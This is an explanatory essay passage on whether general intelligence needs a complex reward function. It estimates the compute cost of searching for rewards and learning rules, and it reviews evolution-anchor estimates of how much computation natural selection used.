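But the human text may have taken the place of a complex reward. People's inborn drives influence what they notice, teach, argue about and write down. A network that learns to predict their writing gets many of the effects of these drives without having them. Byrnes worried that a curious machine might study clouds forever and ignore people and technology. A language model doesn't need a special reward to prevent this, because human writers have already chosen the subjects. On this view, evolution's long search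 was still necessary, and AI developers have copied its results.

Both accounts fit the history of language models. The experiments with random rewards and with different pretraining data support the second account, because they show how much the effect of a short reward depends on what the learner already knows. AlphaZero supports the first, but only for board games. None of these experiments trained a system as broad as a language model without any human data, which would be a clearer test.

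The difference matters more for abilities that people have never demonstrated in writing, because a system would have to learn them from its environment and reward, perhaps by combining skills it picked up from text. For the abilities that language models already have, developers can use existing text instead of repeating evolution's search.

### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes doesn't count language models as generally intelligent, so he wouldn't accept them as proof that a simple objective is enough. In 2025 he said that language models can't run a company, and that teaching an AI to drive had taken dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion. Asterisk reports that he expects general intelligence to need a more brain-like design, which keeps learning and plans with a model of the world. The knowledge in today's language models is fixed once training ends. Marblestone notes in Asterisk that many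 AI researchers disagree, and think a large enough language model may already know so much that it doesn't need to keep learning.

Pretraining shouldn't count against a language model if years of earlier experience don't count against a person learning to drive. After pretraining, a model can sometimes learn a lot from very little data. For example, Cai and colleagues' models improved with the help of about 20 worked solutions per round. In the 2026 results, models learn to use tools, work through tasks with many steps and produce finished documents, as well as answer exam questions.

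Running a company is a harder test because it involves learning on the job for months or years, which the training experiments above didn't test. But if continual learning is what language models lack, they need a better learner. Byrnes's objection would then be a reason to doubt that today's language models are generally intelligent, but not a reason to think that general intelligence needs a complex reward.

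## How a reward function can be searched for, and at what cost

Suppose that general intelligence does need a complex reward function and that nobody can write it by hand. Developers would then need an outer search. Singh and colleagues listed all 54,000 of their candidates in advance, which is impossible for a reward with hundreds of adjustable parts. A larger search has to use early results to decide what to try next:

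1. Propose a pool of n candidate reward functions.
2. Train a new learner under each candidate for a whole lifetime.
3. Score each trained learner on the true aim, meaning whatever the designer actually wants.
4. Keep the candidate whose learner scored best.
5. Make a new pool of variations on it and go back to step 2.

If the search runs for R rounds and one lifetime costs C, the total cost is n × R × C.

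For general intelligence, the score in step 3 could come from a long series of exams and work projects. Such a test is probably easier to write than the reward, because it only has to recognise a capable system and doesn't have to guide an untrained one. It can also be slow, since the search uses it once per lifetime, whereas the reward has to be computed throughout learning. But one score per lifetime is very little to learn from. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Branwen imagines running a business where the only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. The owner gets one bit of information about millions or billions of decisions, and can't tell whether the company failed because of its accountant, its location or a war.

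The designer also has to decide whether to score performance throughout learning or only at the end. Grimmer's *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground* compares the first to regular assignments and the second to a final exam. In Grimmer's model of evolution, every failure in childhood carries a risk of death, so natural selection favours animals that perform well while they are still learning. Engineers can restart a simulated robot that walks off a cliff, so they can wait until the end of learning to score it. Some inborn rewards may have evolved mainly to keep young animals alive while they learned, and a search for machine intelligence could do without those.

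### What one lifetime costs

Researchers count computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Cotra's "lifetime anchor" estimates how much of it a human brain does while growing up:

10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

A billion seconds is about 32 years. The figure for the brain's speed is roughly Joe Carlsmith's median estimate of how much computation it would take to match what a brain does, and it is very uncertain.

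Cotra then multiplies the result by a factor centred on 1,000, partly because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their biological counterparts. Byrnes thinks this counts the inefficiency twice, because Carlsmith's figure already translates the work of neurons into computer arithmetic. He expects a mature design to need less computation than the brain figure, since a programmer can replace a 30-neuron circuit that produces a regular rhythm with one line of code that computes a sine wave. The examples below use 10^24 FLOP without adjustment.

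### How many lifetimes a search needs

Choosing the best of n candidates has n possible outcomes, so it yields at most log₂ n bits of information. With 1,024 candidates, the limit is 10 bits.

A reward function can be modeled as a row of 100 switches, each with one right position. In the first round, the search tries all 1,024 settings of the first ten switches, using one lifetime for each, and keeps the best. Each later round does the same with the next ten. After ten rounds and 10,240 lifetimes, all 100 switches are right. At 10^24 FLOP per lifetime, the search uses about 10^28 FLOP. A reward function with 10,000 switches would take 1,000 rounds, about 10^6 lifetimes and 10^30 FLOP.

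This ideal case assumes that a reward with ten switches right produces a noticeably better learner than one with nine. If the learner shows no improvement until all 100 are right, the search can only guess. There are 2^100 possible settings, or about 10^30, so it would need around 10^30 lifetimes and 10^54 FLOP.

The ideal case also assumes that scores are reliable, but two learners trained under the same reward can score differently by luck. Suppose one candidate in the pool of 1,024 is better than the rest by one standard deviation of this luck. The luckiest of the others will typically score about 3.2 standard deviations above their average, so the better candidate will usually lose. Running each candidate 25 times and averaging its scores reduces the standard deviation to a fifth. The better candidate then leads by five of these smaller standard deviations and will usually win, but the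 search needs 25 times as many lifetimes. Singh and colleagues averaged each candidate's score over 200 grids.

A search can use fewer lifetimes if its pools are smaller. The table shows the ideal search for a 100-bit reward, and how long it would take if each lifetime lasted a month and all the lifetimes in a pool ran in parallel.

| Candidates per pool | Bits per round | Rounds | Lifetimes | FLOP | Time |
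|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100 | 200 | 2 × 10^26 | 8 years 4 months |
| 16 | 4 | 25 | 400 | 4 × 10^26 | 2 years 1 month |
| 1,024 | 10 | 10 | 10,240 | 10^28 | 10 months |

Doubling the pool doubles the compute a round needs but adds only one bit to what the round finds. Small pools therefore use much less compute overall, but they need more rounds, which must run one after another because each pool consists of variations on the last winner. Finding the 10,000-bit reward would take 83 years with pools of 1,024. Pools of a million would still take about 42 years and use about 500 times as much compute. Byrnes's guess that a search with month-long lifetimes could find only dozens of bits is a little pessimistic for a 100-bit reward under ideal conditions, but about right for anything much longer.

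A learner's lifetime might take less time to run if many copies of the learner could gather experience at once and combine what they learned, as AlphaZero did by playing many games in parallel. But some learning has to happen in order, since algebra makes little sense to someone who hasn't learned arithmetic.

### Cheap tests first

Most candidates in a large pool are probably bad, and a short trial may be enough to reject them. Suppose the search gives each of 1,024 candidates 1/1,024 of a lifetime, keeps the better half, gives those twice as long, and repeats this until one candidate gets a full lifetime. Each of the 11 stages takes one lifetime in total, so the whole pool takes 11 lifetimes instead of 1,024. The 100-bit search would then need about 110 lifetimes, or 10^26 FLOP.

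The saving depends on early results predicting later ones. For a human-length lifetime, the first stage would score each reward by what the learner could do after 11 days. A newborn's interest in faces might look useless at that age. In the grid experiment where food appeared only halfway through life, an early test that counted meals would have scored every reward zero.

Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, searched for new kinds of curiosity reward using tests that needed little computing. Each candidate was a small program of up to seven operations, built from parts such as neural networks, memory buffers and distance measures. Removing duplicates and programs that could not work left about 52,000. Testing them all in the most demanding environments would have taken decades on a graphics processor, so they tested programs in a simple grid world,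 where an agent ran for 2,500 steps and its score was the number of different squares it visited.

The search saved computation in two other ways. It stopped a trial early if the agent was clearly doing worse than agents trained under the best programs so far. It also predicted how good a program would be from its operations. The predictions were only moderately accurate, with a correlation of 0.54, but they allowed the search to try promising programs first and skip half of all the programs. It tested 26,000 programs in the equivalent of 13 days on one graphics processor, or about 44 seconds per program.

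The winning program uses only five operations. It trains a network to predict the agent's last action from the situation that followed, then gives a large reward when the network's predictions for the old and new situations differ greatly. Alet and colleagues believe nobody had proposed it before, perhaps because it looked too simple to work. Another successful program was so complicated that they had trouble understanding it.

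About 0.5% of the programs were clearly better than the rest. Finding any one of these takes only about 8 bits, while singling out a particular program from the 52,000 takes about 16. Random guessing would find one of the best 0.5% after about 200 tries on average. The number of lifetimes a search needs therefore depends on how common good rewards are, and a long reward function may be fairly easy to find if many others work equally well. Nobody knows what share of possible rewards would lead to general intelligence.

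Alet and colleagues also searched for the best way to combine the curiosity reward i with the environment's own reward r. Among 2,500 formulas, the winner was

combined reward = [ (1 + i − t/T) i + (t/T) r ] / (1 + i)

where t is the agent's age and T is the length of its life. When i is small, the agent starts out learning almost entirely from curiosity and ends up learning mostly from r. This is a simple version of the age-dependent training signals that Marblestone suspects evolution built, although the search chose the formula in only one environment, a game about landing a spacecraft.

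### Using more than the winner

The limit of 10 bits per round applies only if the search keeps the winner and ignores everything else. *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (Miconi, 2021) describes a search that uses every score. It evolved a network of 70 neurons that had to learn simple memory tasks within its lifetime. In each generation, the search made 1,000 randomly altered copies of the network, ran each through a lifetime of 400 trials of a task, and measured its errors. It then moved the original network towards the alterations that had helped and away from those that had hurt.

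Miconi's search adjusted the starting strength and capacity for change of every connection in a network, 9,800 numbers in all. It ran for 1,000 generations, or about a million lifetimes. Recording only the winners would have yielded at most 10,000 bits, about one for each number. The evolved networks learned to judge whether two signals in a row were the same, a task that had not come up during evolution. Miconi evolved the learner rather than its reward, but the same method could adjust the numbers in a reward function. Grimmer argues that natural selection works in much the same way, as a noisy climb towards higher fitness.

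Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, removed much of the guesswork by calculating which way to change the reward. Let η stand for the reward's adjustable numbers and θ for the agent's. One step of learning changes the agent to

θ′ = θ + α g(θ, η)

where g is the direction that increases the reward. Because η appears in this formula, calculus can show how a small change in the reward would have changed the agent, and therefore its score F:

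dF/dη = (dF/dθ′) × (dθ′/dη)

For example, if one more unit of reward for picking up a key raises θ′ by 0.1, and each unit of θ′ adds 5 points to the score, then one more unit of reward adds 0.5 points. The same run computes this effect for every number in the reward function at once. Zheng and colleagues' reward function was a neural network with more than 30,000 such numbers, compared with the seven that Singh and colleagues set by trying out candidates.

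The agents lived in small grid worlds. The search ran 64 lifetimes in parallel and updated the reward 200,000 times. In the world with the shortest lifetimes, at most 500 steps each, it used at least half a million lifetimes. In the world with the longest lifetimes, it used far fewer, perhaps as few as 2,000.

In one world, the agent had to find a hidden goal that stayed in the same place throughout the agent's life. The learned reward encouraged it to visit new squares until it found the goal, and then to keep returning to it. Two standard curiosity rewards kept drawing the agent away after it had found the goal. In another world, the agent needed a key to open any of three boxes. Agents that learned from the boxes' own rewards never opened one, while agents given the learned reward were led to the key first. In a third, the best and worst objects swapped values every 250 episodes, and the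 learned reward began to discourage the agent's habits shortly before each swap.

These rewards could do more than a conventional reward function because they had a memory of the agent's whole life. Without that memory, they worked much worse. As with the simulated bird that hunted worms in corridors, part of the benefit came from giving the system a memory that its learner lacked. On the same tasks, the learned rewards beat one method of passing on a trained policy but did worse than another, whose agents didn't have to start from scratch. The rewards were more useful when the agent changed. Agents could still learn from them when their controls were reversed, when they could move diagonally, or when they used Q-learning instead of the learning method used in the search.

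The calculation becomes impractical over long lifetimes, because it has to follow the effect of a reward through every later step of learning. Zheng and colleagues followed it through only five updates of the agent's policy and used a second network to estimate the score for the rest of the lifetime. A human-length life would involve far more updates, so the search would have to rely almost entirely on the estimate. The method also works only if small changes in the reward affect the score. If the learners always fail completely, the calculation gives zero, which provides no direction for improving the reward.

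### Language models as proposers

A search also needs fewer lifetimes if its first guesses are good. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's language model GPT-4 write reward functions for simulated robots. They gave it a description of the task and the parts of the simulator's code that define what the robot can sense and do. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions in Python, and a learner trained under each. GPT-4 then received the best function and a record of how each part of its reward had changed during training, and wrote 16 new versions. They ran this search five times per task, with five rounds in each run, which produced 400 reward functions per task.

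The resulting rewards matched or beat those written by human experts on 24 of 29 tasks, even though the learner's settings had been tuned to suit the human rewards. The generated rewards were often quite unlike the human ones, especially on harder tasks. Two rounds of 16 rewards worked better than 32 first attempts, so the search improved on GPT-4's initial ideas. The detailed record of training also helped, since the average result on one group of tasks fell by 28.6% when GPT-4 was given only the robot's scores on the task.

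Choosing the best of 16 gives 4 bits, so five rounds and a final choice among five runs give about 22 bits. A dozen-line reward function contains far more information than that. Most of it must have come from GPT-4's training and the simulator's code, and some from the training records. The search for a complex reward could therefore be short if a language model already contains most of the information the reward needs. In the terms used earlier, the model is context, and selection has to supply only the remaining bits.

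The same fact limits the method. GPT-4 could write rewards for robot hands because people have written a great deal about robots, distances and rewards. Nobody has written down the reward function of the human brain, so a model would have to work it out from neuroscience and its own reasoning. Better models may be able to do this. Ma and colleagues found that model quality mattered, since the older GPT-3.5 gave worse results, although it still equalled or beat the human-written rewards on most tasks in one group.

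A good reward wasn't always enough. One task was to spin a pen continuously in a simulated hand. A learner that started from scratch couldn't complete a single spin, but one that first practised turning the pen to random positions learned to spin it many times in a row. Both used the same reward function, so the difference came from the earlier practice.

Eureka also relied on people to supply the score for each task. For goals that are hard to measure, Ma and colleagues tried replacing the automatic feedback with a person's written comments. Using these comments, the search produced a simulated humanoid that ran a little more slowly but looked safer and more stable, and most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred it. Relying on written comments limits the size of the search, because a person can comment on a few dozen trials but probably not on 10,000.

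### Searching for a learning rule

A learning rule, such as the Q-learning formula, determines how a learner changes in response to its reward. If general intelligence needs a better learner rather than a more complex reward, an outer search could look for a learning rule instead of a reward function. The total compute would still be the number of lifetimes times the compute for each.

*Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) reports that attempts to find a learning rule with very little built-in structure had so far failed. It describes a more modest search that learned one part of a rule and kept a standard framework for the rest. Researchers then studied the result and used it to write a short formula that performed very well on simulated robots. A search can therefore give people an idea to simplify, which takes fewer resources than having it produce a finished design.

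DeepMind's DiscoRL got further with less structure. Its learning rule is itself a neural network, which at first changes agents more or less at random (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025, *disco rl*). Hundreds of agents learn under this rule in parallel, each in its own environment. The search then calculates how to adjust the rule so that the agents would have done better, much as Zheng and colleagues did with rewards. Agents also make predictions with no meaning specified in advance, and the rule determines how they are used. Some of these predictions turned out to anticipate large rewards and how varied the agent's future actions would be. In effect, the search produced something that does part of the job of the value estimates in Q-learning.

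The search found the first version of the rule using 57 Atari games, and this version did well in two other collections of environments without further adjustment. The search found a second version using all 103 environments. Oh and colleagues found that performance rose with the number and variety of environments and with the total amount of experience. The rule outperformed many designed by people. Throughout the search, the reward was whatever each environment supplied, so learning improved without a more detailed reward.

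Researchers still use evolution to search for better learners. Grimmer mentions 2026 work by Wong and colleagues, who used it to improve how neural networks learn to simulate physical laws. It is hard to tell which search method is most efficient. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that researchers had hardly compared the methods.

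| Search | What it adjusted | Size of the search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Seven reward values | 54,000 rewards, about 10.8 million lifetimes | A reward for opening boxes as well as eating |
| Alet and colleagues | Curiosity programs | 26,000 programs, 13 processor-days | Similar to the best human designs |
| Zheng and colleagues | A reward network | 200,000 updates, 64 parallel lifetimes | Near-ideal exploration in small grids |
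| Ma and colleagues | Reward code | 400 rewards per task | Equal to or better than experts on 24 of 29 tasks |
| Miconi | A learner's 9,800 inborn numbers | About a million lifetimes | Learned a task absent from its evolution |
| Oh and colleagues | A learning rule | Hundreds of parallel agents, up to 103 environments | Better than many human-designed rules |

### From small tasks to large ones

All of these searches used lifetimes that took a tiny fraction of the 10^24 FLOP in a full lifetime. If rewards found this way still work in much larger systems, developers could do nearly all of the searching with small lifetimes and run only a few full ones at the end. For example, 10,000 trials at a thousandth of the full compute, followed by ten full lifetimes, would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

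There is some evidence that programs found in one environment also work in others. Alet and colleagues took the best 2,000 programs from their grid world and tried them in two quite different environments, the spacecraft game and a swinging robot arm. More than 90% of the programs that had clearly done well in the grid did well there too. They then tried the best 16 on two simulated walking robots with lifetimes of 500,000 steps, 200 times as long as in the grid. These performed about as well as published curiosity rewards, and much better than constant or random ones.

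Learning rules have also transferred to new settings. A rule that *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) found in toy environments worked to some extent on Atari games. DiscoRL's rule worked for agents with many more parameters and much more data than the agents used in the search.

But a factor of 200 is small compared with what a search for general intelligence would need. Even if a person made only one decision per second, a billion seconds of experience would be 2,000 times as long as the walking robots' lives. The learner would also be much more capable, and Sorg and colleagues' simulated bird no longer needed its bonus for neglected actions once it could plan far enough ahead. A search that uses small, weak learners could therefore add terms to the reward that a larger, more capable learner doesn't need. Some of these terms might hold it back, as the standard curiosity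 rewards did once Zheng and colleagues' agents had found their goal.

General rewards, such as curiosity, have carried over best, and can be useful in a grid or a robot simulator. A reward for listening to speech would do nothing in a grid world, which has no speakers. Testing it would require an environment with speakers and a lifetime long enough for the learner to benefit from understanding them. Tests that use little compute are therefore most useful for finding short, general rewards like those on Byrnes's list. They are much less useful for finding the many specialised, slow-acting rewards that Marblestone has in mind, which are the ones that would make the search long.

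## How much computation evolution used

Natural selection is the only outer search known to have produced general intelligence, so it can be used to estimate how much computation such a search needs. If researchers can't find a better method than evolution's, they may need as much computation as evolution used. Cotra's 2020 report on AI forecasts puts that amount at about 10^41 FLOP, which she calls the evolution anchor. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, quote an estimate that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly five quadrillion times less. If a search for a complex reward needs anywhere near 10^41 FLOP, it is out of reach.

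### Counting worms

*A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022) reproduces Cotra's derivation. Cotra starts with how long animals have had neurons. Nearly all animals have them, so nervous systems probably appeared around the time animals split from other complex life, some 600 million years ago. That is about 2 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounds to 10^16.

Next she estimates how much computation was going on at any moment. Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes, which are tiny worms, are alive today. If there are 10^21 of them and each does the equivalent of 10,000 FLOP per second, together they do 10^25. The world's 7 billion people, at 10^15 each, do about 7 × 10^24. But there were far fewer people for most of history, so Cotra treats the average ancestor as something like a nematode:

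10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second = 10^41 FLOP

The figure for each worm is very uncertain. *How many neurons are there* (2018) estimates that the Earth has 10^23 to 10^24 neurons, so Cotra's 10^25 FLOP per second works out to only 10 to 100 FLOP per second per neuron. Assuming 1,000 instead would raise the total to between 10^42 and 10^43 FLOP.

Shulman and Bostrom had already made a similar estimate using insects in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* (2012). They assumed 10^19 insects with 100,000 neurons each, as in a fruit fly, then multiplied by ten to cover other animals, which makes 10^25 neurons. The most abstract models of a neuron might need as little as 1 FLOP per second, a very simple model takes about 1,000, and an electrically realistic one takes about a million. A model that also divides the cell into compartments could take 10,000 times more than the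 electrically realistic one.

They then estimated that a computer would need to run at 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year. The lower figure seems to be a slip, because 10^25 neurons at 1 FLOP per second each, sped up a billion times, require 10^34 FLOP per second. A year at the corrected speeds would take 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP. The bottom of this range is close to Cotra's figure, and the range is wide almost entirely because people disagree about how much detail a simulated neuron needs.

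In 2012, the fastest supercomputer ran at 10^16 FLOP per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. A century at that pace would multiply the supercomputer's speed by 10^15, to 10^31 FLOP per second, which is a thousand times slower than the corrected lower figure requires.

### What the neuron count leaves out

Ahuja and Schmidt collected published criticisms of Cotra's figure and estimated how much each would change it.

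| Change to the calculation | New total in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Add a simple simulated environment | Still 10^41 |
| Bound the total by the Earth's energy and the physics of computing | 10^45 |
| Simulate living things and their surroundings atom by atom | 10^60 |
| Correct for the Earth having been lucky | 10^41 to 10^47 |
| Convert the Earth's energy at the efficiency of a human body | At most 2 × 10^40 |

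Sempere objects that neurons respond to an animal's surroundings, so anyone rerunning evolution would have to simulate those too, just as AlphaGo's training needed a simulated Go board. He doesn't give a total, but he mentions simulations of the atmosphere and the video game Minecraft, which runs on hardware capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running such programs throughout evolution would add between 5 × 10^27 and about 4 × 10^29 FLOP, which is negligible next to 10^41 FLOP.

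One Minecraft world would be very small for 10^21 animals, however. A more generous design could divide the Earth's surface into squares ten metres across and give each a processor that does 10^12 FLOP per second. The 5 × 10^12 squares would need 5 × 10^24 FLOP per second, half as much as Cotra allows for all the animals. Giving every worm its own Minecraft-sized simulation would bring the total to about 5 × 10^48 FLOP. The amount needed depends on how simple a world can be and still produce intelligence, which nobody knows. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours on that question and made little progress.

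*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues that counting neurons is the wrong approach altogether. During a lifetime, activity in the brain is what makes the animal more capable, so it makes sense to count it. Across generations, DNA is what changes, and whether it spreads depends on the heart, the gut and the weather as well as the brain. The essay therefore counts atoms: 10^28 in a person, times 10^10 people, times a million for other life and the environment. At one operation per atom per second for 10^16 seconds, the total is 10^60 FLOP. (The essay itself prints 10^70, apparently by mistake.)

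This is a good reason to doubt that 10^41 is a strict upper limit. But 10^60 is the computation needed to simulate a planet atom by atom, and a search only has to find out which designs do better, which doesn't depend on the exact motion of most atoms in a worm. The factor of a million is also a guess, and one operation per atom is probably far too few for a real molecular simulation.

Ege Erdil, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, tried to avoid such choices by starting from energy. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information:

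E = k T ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 3 degrees above absolute zero, roughly the temperature of space, the minimum is about 3 × 10^−23 joules. The Earth receives about 4 × 10^24 joules from the sun each year, enough for some 10^47 erasures. Erdil cuts this by about 11 orders of magnitude, because one FLOP takes many erasures, brains are far less efficient than the limit, little of the energy goes into anything related to evolution, and the Earth is about 100 times warmer than space. That leaves 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

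Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical limit with the efficiency of real bodies. They worked out how many FLOP a person's brain does for each joule of food they eat, and for each joule the brain uses. The first gives an upper bound of about 2 × 10^40 FLOP for all of evolution, and the second about 6 × 10^40. Their best guesses are much lower, near 2 × 10^37 and 9 × 10^37.

These bounds depend on more than the brain's efficiency. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so at 10^15 FLOP per second it does 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, a billion years of sunlight would power about 2 × 10^47 FLOP. The bounds are much lower, so they must also rest on other assumptions, such as the fraction of the sunlight's energy that reaches nervous systems. That fraction is certainly tiny, since plants capture only a little of the light, animals eat only some of the plants, and nerves use only part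 of an animal's energy. But a tenfold error in it would change the bounds tenfold. The agreement with Cotra is reassuring, but not precise enough to favor 2 × 10^40 over 10^41.

Jennifer Lin, in a review that Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, raises two problems that are harder to quantify. Simulated brains need bodies with senses and limbs to connect them to their world, or selection can't act on them. The simulation also needs a large enough space of possible brain designs. Evolution could change how a brain is wired, how its activity changes from moment to moment, and how its structure develops during life. Lin thinks that this space is much larger than the one AI researchers had explored by 2020, and that nobody knows how to specify it.

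The second problem also applies to a search for rewards, because more computation helps only if the answer is among the candidates. Alet and colleagues searched among curiosity programs of up to seven operations, so no amount of computation would have led them to a program with eight.

### Whether the Earth was lucky

All of these figures assume that evolution on an Earth-like planet would normally produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that our existence is poor evidence for this because of an observation selection effect. Even if intelligence arose on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, everyone who wondered about the question would live on a planet where it did. So 10^41 FLOP might be enough only with extraordinary luck.

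How much luck we should suspect depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss. Heads creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and tails creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You wake up and learn that your room number is 10 or lower. One rule, the self-sampling assumption, treats you as a random pick from the people who exist. Everyone has a number that low after heads but only 1% do after tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. A second rule, the self-indication assumption, also treats your existence as evidence for possibilities with more people. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you learn your room number, which cancels the evidence from the number and leaves heads and tails equally likely.

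If the second rule is right, the worry about luck largely disappears, because there are far more observers like us in a universe where intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom accept that some people will dislike drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. Under the first rule alone, we need evidence beyond what the selection effect guarantees we would see.

Other clever animals provide some evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have good memories and use tools. Crows and elephants also became clever along separate branches. Our existence guarantees that intelligence evolved in our own line, but not that it evolved so far in others. So getting from a simple nervous system to a crow's abilities is probably not extremely hard.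 This evidence doesn't show how hard it was to get from there to human abilities, or rule out luck that all these animals share, such as having neurons at all.

Timing provides more evidence. The physicist Brandon Carter proposed that evolution had to pass several "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. If many people each had one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we heard only from those who succeeded, even a lock that usually takes a million years would have taken them a fraction of an hour. The hard locks would all have taken them about equally long on average, and about the same amount of time would be left at the end of the hour.

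The Earth may have about a billion habitable years left. If that is about as long as a typical gap between hard steps, there can't have been very many. The economist Robin Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps, only 21% of planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as ours. *We Might Not Be So Strange* (Ball 2025) reports research suggesting that the steps may be less improbable than Carter thought.

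In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil uses the same reasoning to argue that the change from apes to humans was too quick to be a hard step. If it were one, the history of life would have to include about 100 such steps, which doesn't fit the long waits for developments such as multicellular organisms. If most of what matters for general intelligence appeared in the last few million years, a correction for luck may be unnecessary.

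Otherwise, the correction depends on the number of hard steps. If a planet has to pass n of them, its chance of success within a time T is roughly proportional to T^n, as long as the chance is small. Suppose, as Erdil does using Hanson's model, that only one planet in 10^20 succeeds within about 10 billion years. To make success likely on a single planet, we would have to multiply the time by

10^(20/n)

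With ten hard steps, this is a factor of 100. With three, it is about 5 million, close to the six orders of magnitude that Ahuja and Schmidt would add at most. Running one search for longer takes much less computation than starting 10^20 searches, because the one search keeps each hard step it has passed. With only one hard step, there are no earlier steps to keep, so the factor is the full 10^20. Erdil also notes that in an infinite universe the odds could be far worse than one in 10^20, so the formula doesn't remove the problem entirely.

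For AI, it matters which steps in evolution depended on luck. If they were the origin of life and of complex cells, engineers don't have to repeat them. But a lucky step in the design of learners or rewards would increase the computation a search needs.

### Natural selection as an inefficient search

The figure could be lower because natural selection didn't specifically favor intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom note that a larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, so a cleverer animal may leave fewer offspring. In a dangerous place, most animals die before they can benefit from learning. Much of the selection was also for other traits, such as resistance to parasites. Mutations that had always been fatal kept recurring, because evolution has no record of what failed.

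Cotra similarly argues that the number of nematodes depends on how many the soil and seabed can feed, and is probably far larger than an efficient search would use. She adds that survival is a noisy test of intelligence, since a clever animal can die of an infection and a dull one can find food by chance. Engineers could test directly for the abilities they want and make the tests harder as their systems improve.

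In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope argues that evolution spread its computation over enormous numbers of small, short lives, and that each animal's learning disappeared when it died, except for anything it had passed on. He contrasts this with AI companies, which get a far more capable system from one large training run than from millions of tiny ones using the same total computation. They can still use a few small models to choose the settings for the large run. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn also considers evolutionary algorithms inefficient and gives the evolution anchor less weight than Cotra does.

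Nobody knows how much all this would save. Shulman and Bostrom say it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Saving 10 orders of magnitude would reduce Cotra's figure to 10^31 FLOP.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, rejects this kind of estimate. He expects the decisive advances to come from new kinds of algorithm, and we can't work out how much computation those will require by counting operations in worms. Scott Alexander, reviewing the dispute, compares Cotra's method to a Victorian scientist predicting spaceships from the growth in the size of ocean-going ships. This is a strong objection to treating 10^41 as a forecast, but a weaker objection to treating it as a rough upper bound, since a better algorithm would only reduce the computation required.

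### From evolution's total to the cost of a reward

Even if evolution used 10^41 FLOP, that computation went into searching for bodies, learners and rewards together, so the figure doesn't tell us how much it takes to find a reward function. We can't find the reward's share by dividing up the total, because every life tested all three at once. But engineers who already have a good learner can keep it fixed and vary only the reward, so they don't have to work out whether an animal did well because of its drives, its legs or its immune system.

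The evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP is enough for 10^17 human-scale lifetimes at 10^24 FLOP each. In the ideal selection calculation, a 10,000-bit reward needed only about a million lifetimes. Patel's thousand lines of reward code would be 50 kilobytes, or 400,000 bits. An ideal search that tested 1,024 candidates a round would gain 10 bits each round, so it would find the code in 40,000 rounds, using about 40 million lifetimes and 4 × 10^31 FLOP. That is over two billion times less than the evolution anchor, but still about two million times the compute used to train GPT-4. If each lifetime took a month, the search would take more than 3,000 years. A long reward could therefore be impractical to search for even though the evolution anchor greatly overstates the compute required.

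If a nematode lives for about 12 days, Cotra's total consists of some 10^31 nematode lives of 10^10 FLOP each, rather than 10^17 human-scale lifetimes. A graphics card could do the computation for one of these nematode lives in well under a second. Evolution could use these lives to test a reward for finding food, but not one for listening to speech or caring about status.

Far fewer lives could test distinctively human rewards. Shulman and Bostrom say that fewer than 10 million people were alive at any time before farming. If we apply that number, and a modern brain's 10^15 FLOP per second, to the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, the total is at most about 2 × 10^36 FLOP. That equals 2 × 10^12 full lifetimes, 50,000 times fewer than the anchor implies. This stretch of evolution started from an ape's brain and drives, so this total is a fair guide only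 for engineers who can start from something comparable.

The larger figure could still apply if parts of the reward are useless on their own. Suppose a 10,000-bit reward consists of 204 blocks of 49 switches, and a block has no effect until all its switches are right. Each block has 2^49 possible settings, so trying them all, one block at a time, would take about 10^17 lifetimes. But human evolution is some evidence against blocks this large. With at most 2 × 10^12 lifetimes available, chance alone would be unlikely to find a particular combination of much more than 40 switches. Unless our ancestors were very lucky, their new rewards must have arrived in smaller pieces, each useful as soon as it appeared. An artificial learner might need different rewards that can't be built up this way.

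Noise could also increase the number of lifetimes a search needs. In the earlier example, recognising a candidate that was better by one standard deviation took about 25 trials of each candidate. The number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the square of the advantage, so an advantage of a thousandth of a standard deviation would take 25 million. For noise alone to turn a million lifetimes into 10^17, each improvement would have to be only about one sixty-thousandth of a standard deviation. Natural selection can favour very slight advantages because it works on large populations for many generations. Engineers would look for larger advantages or use a more precise test.

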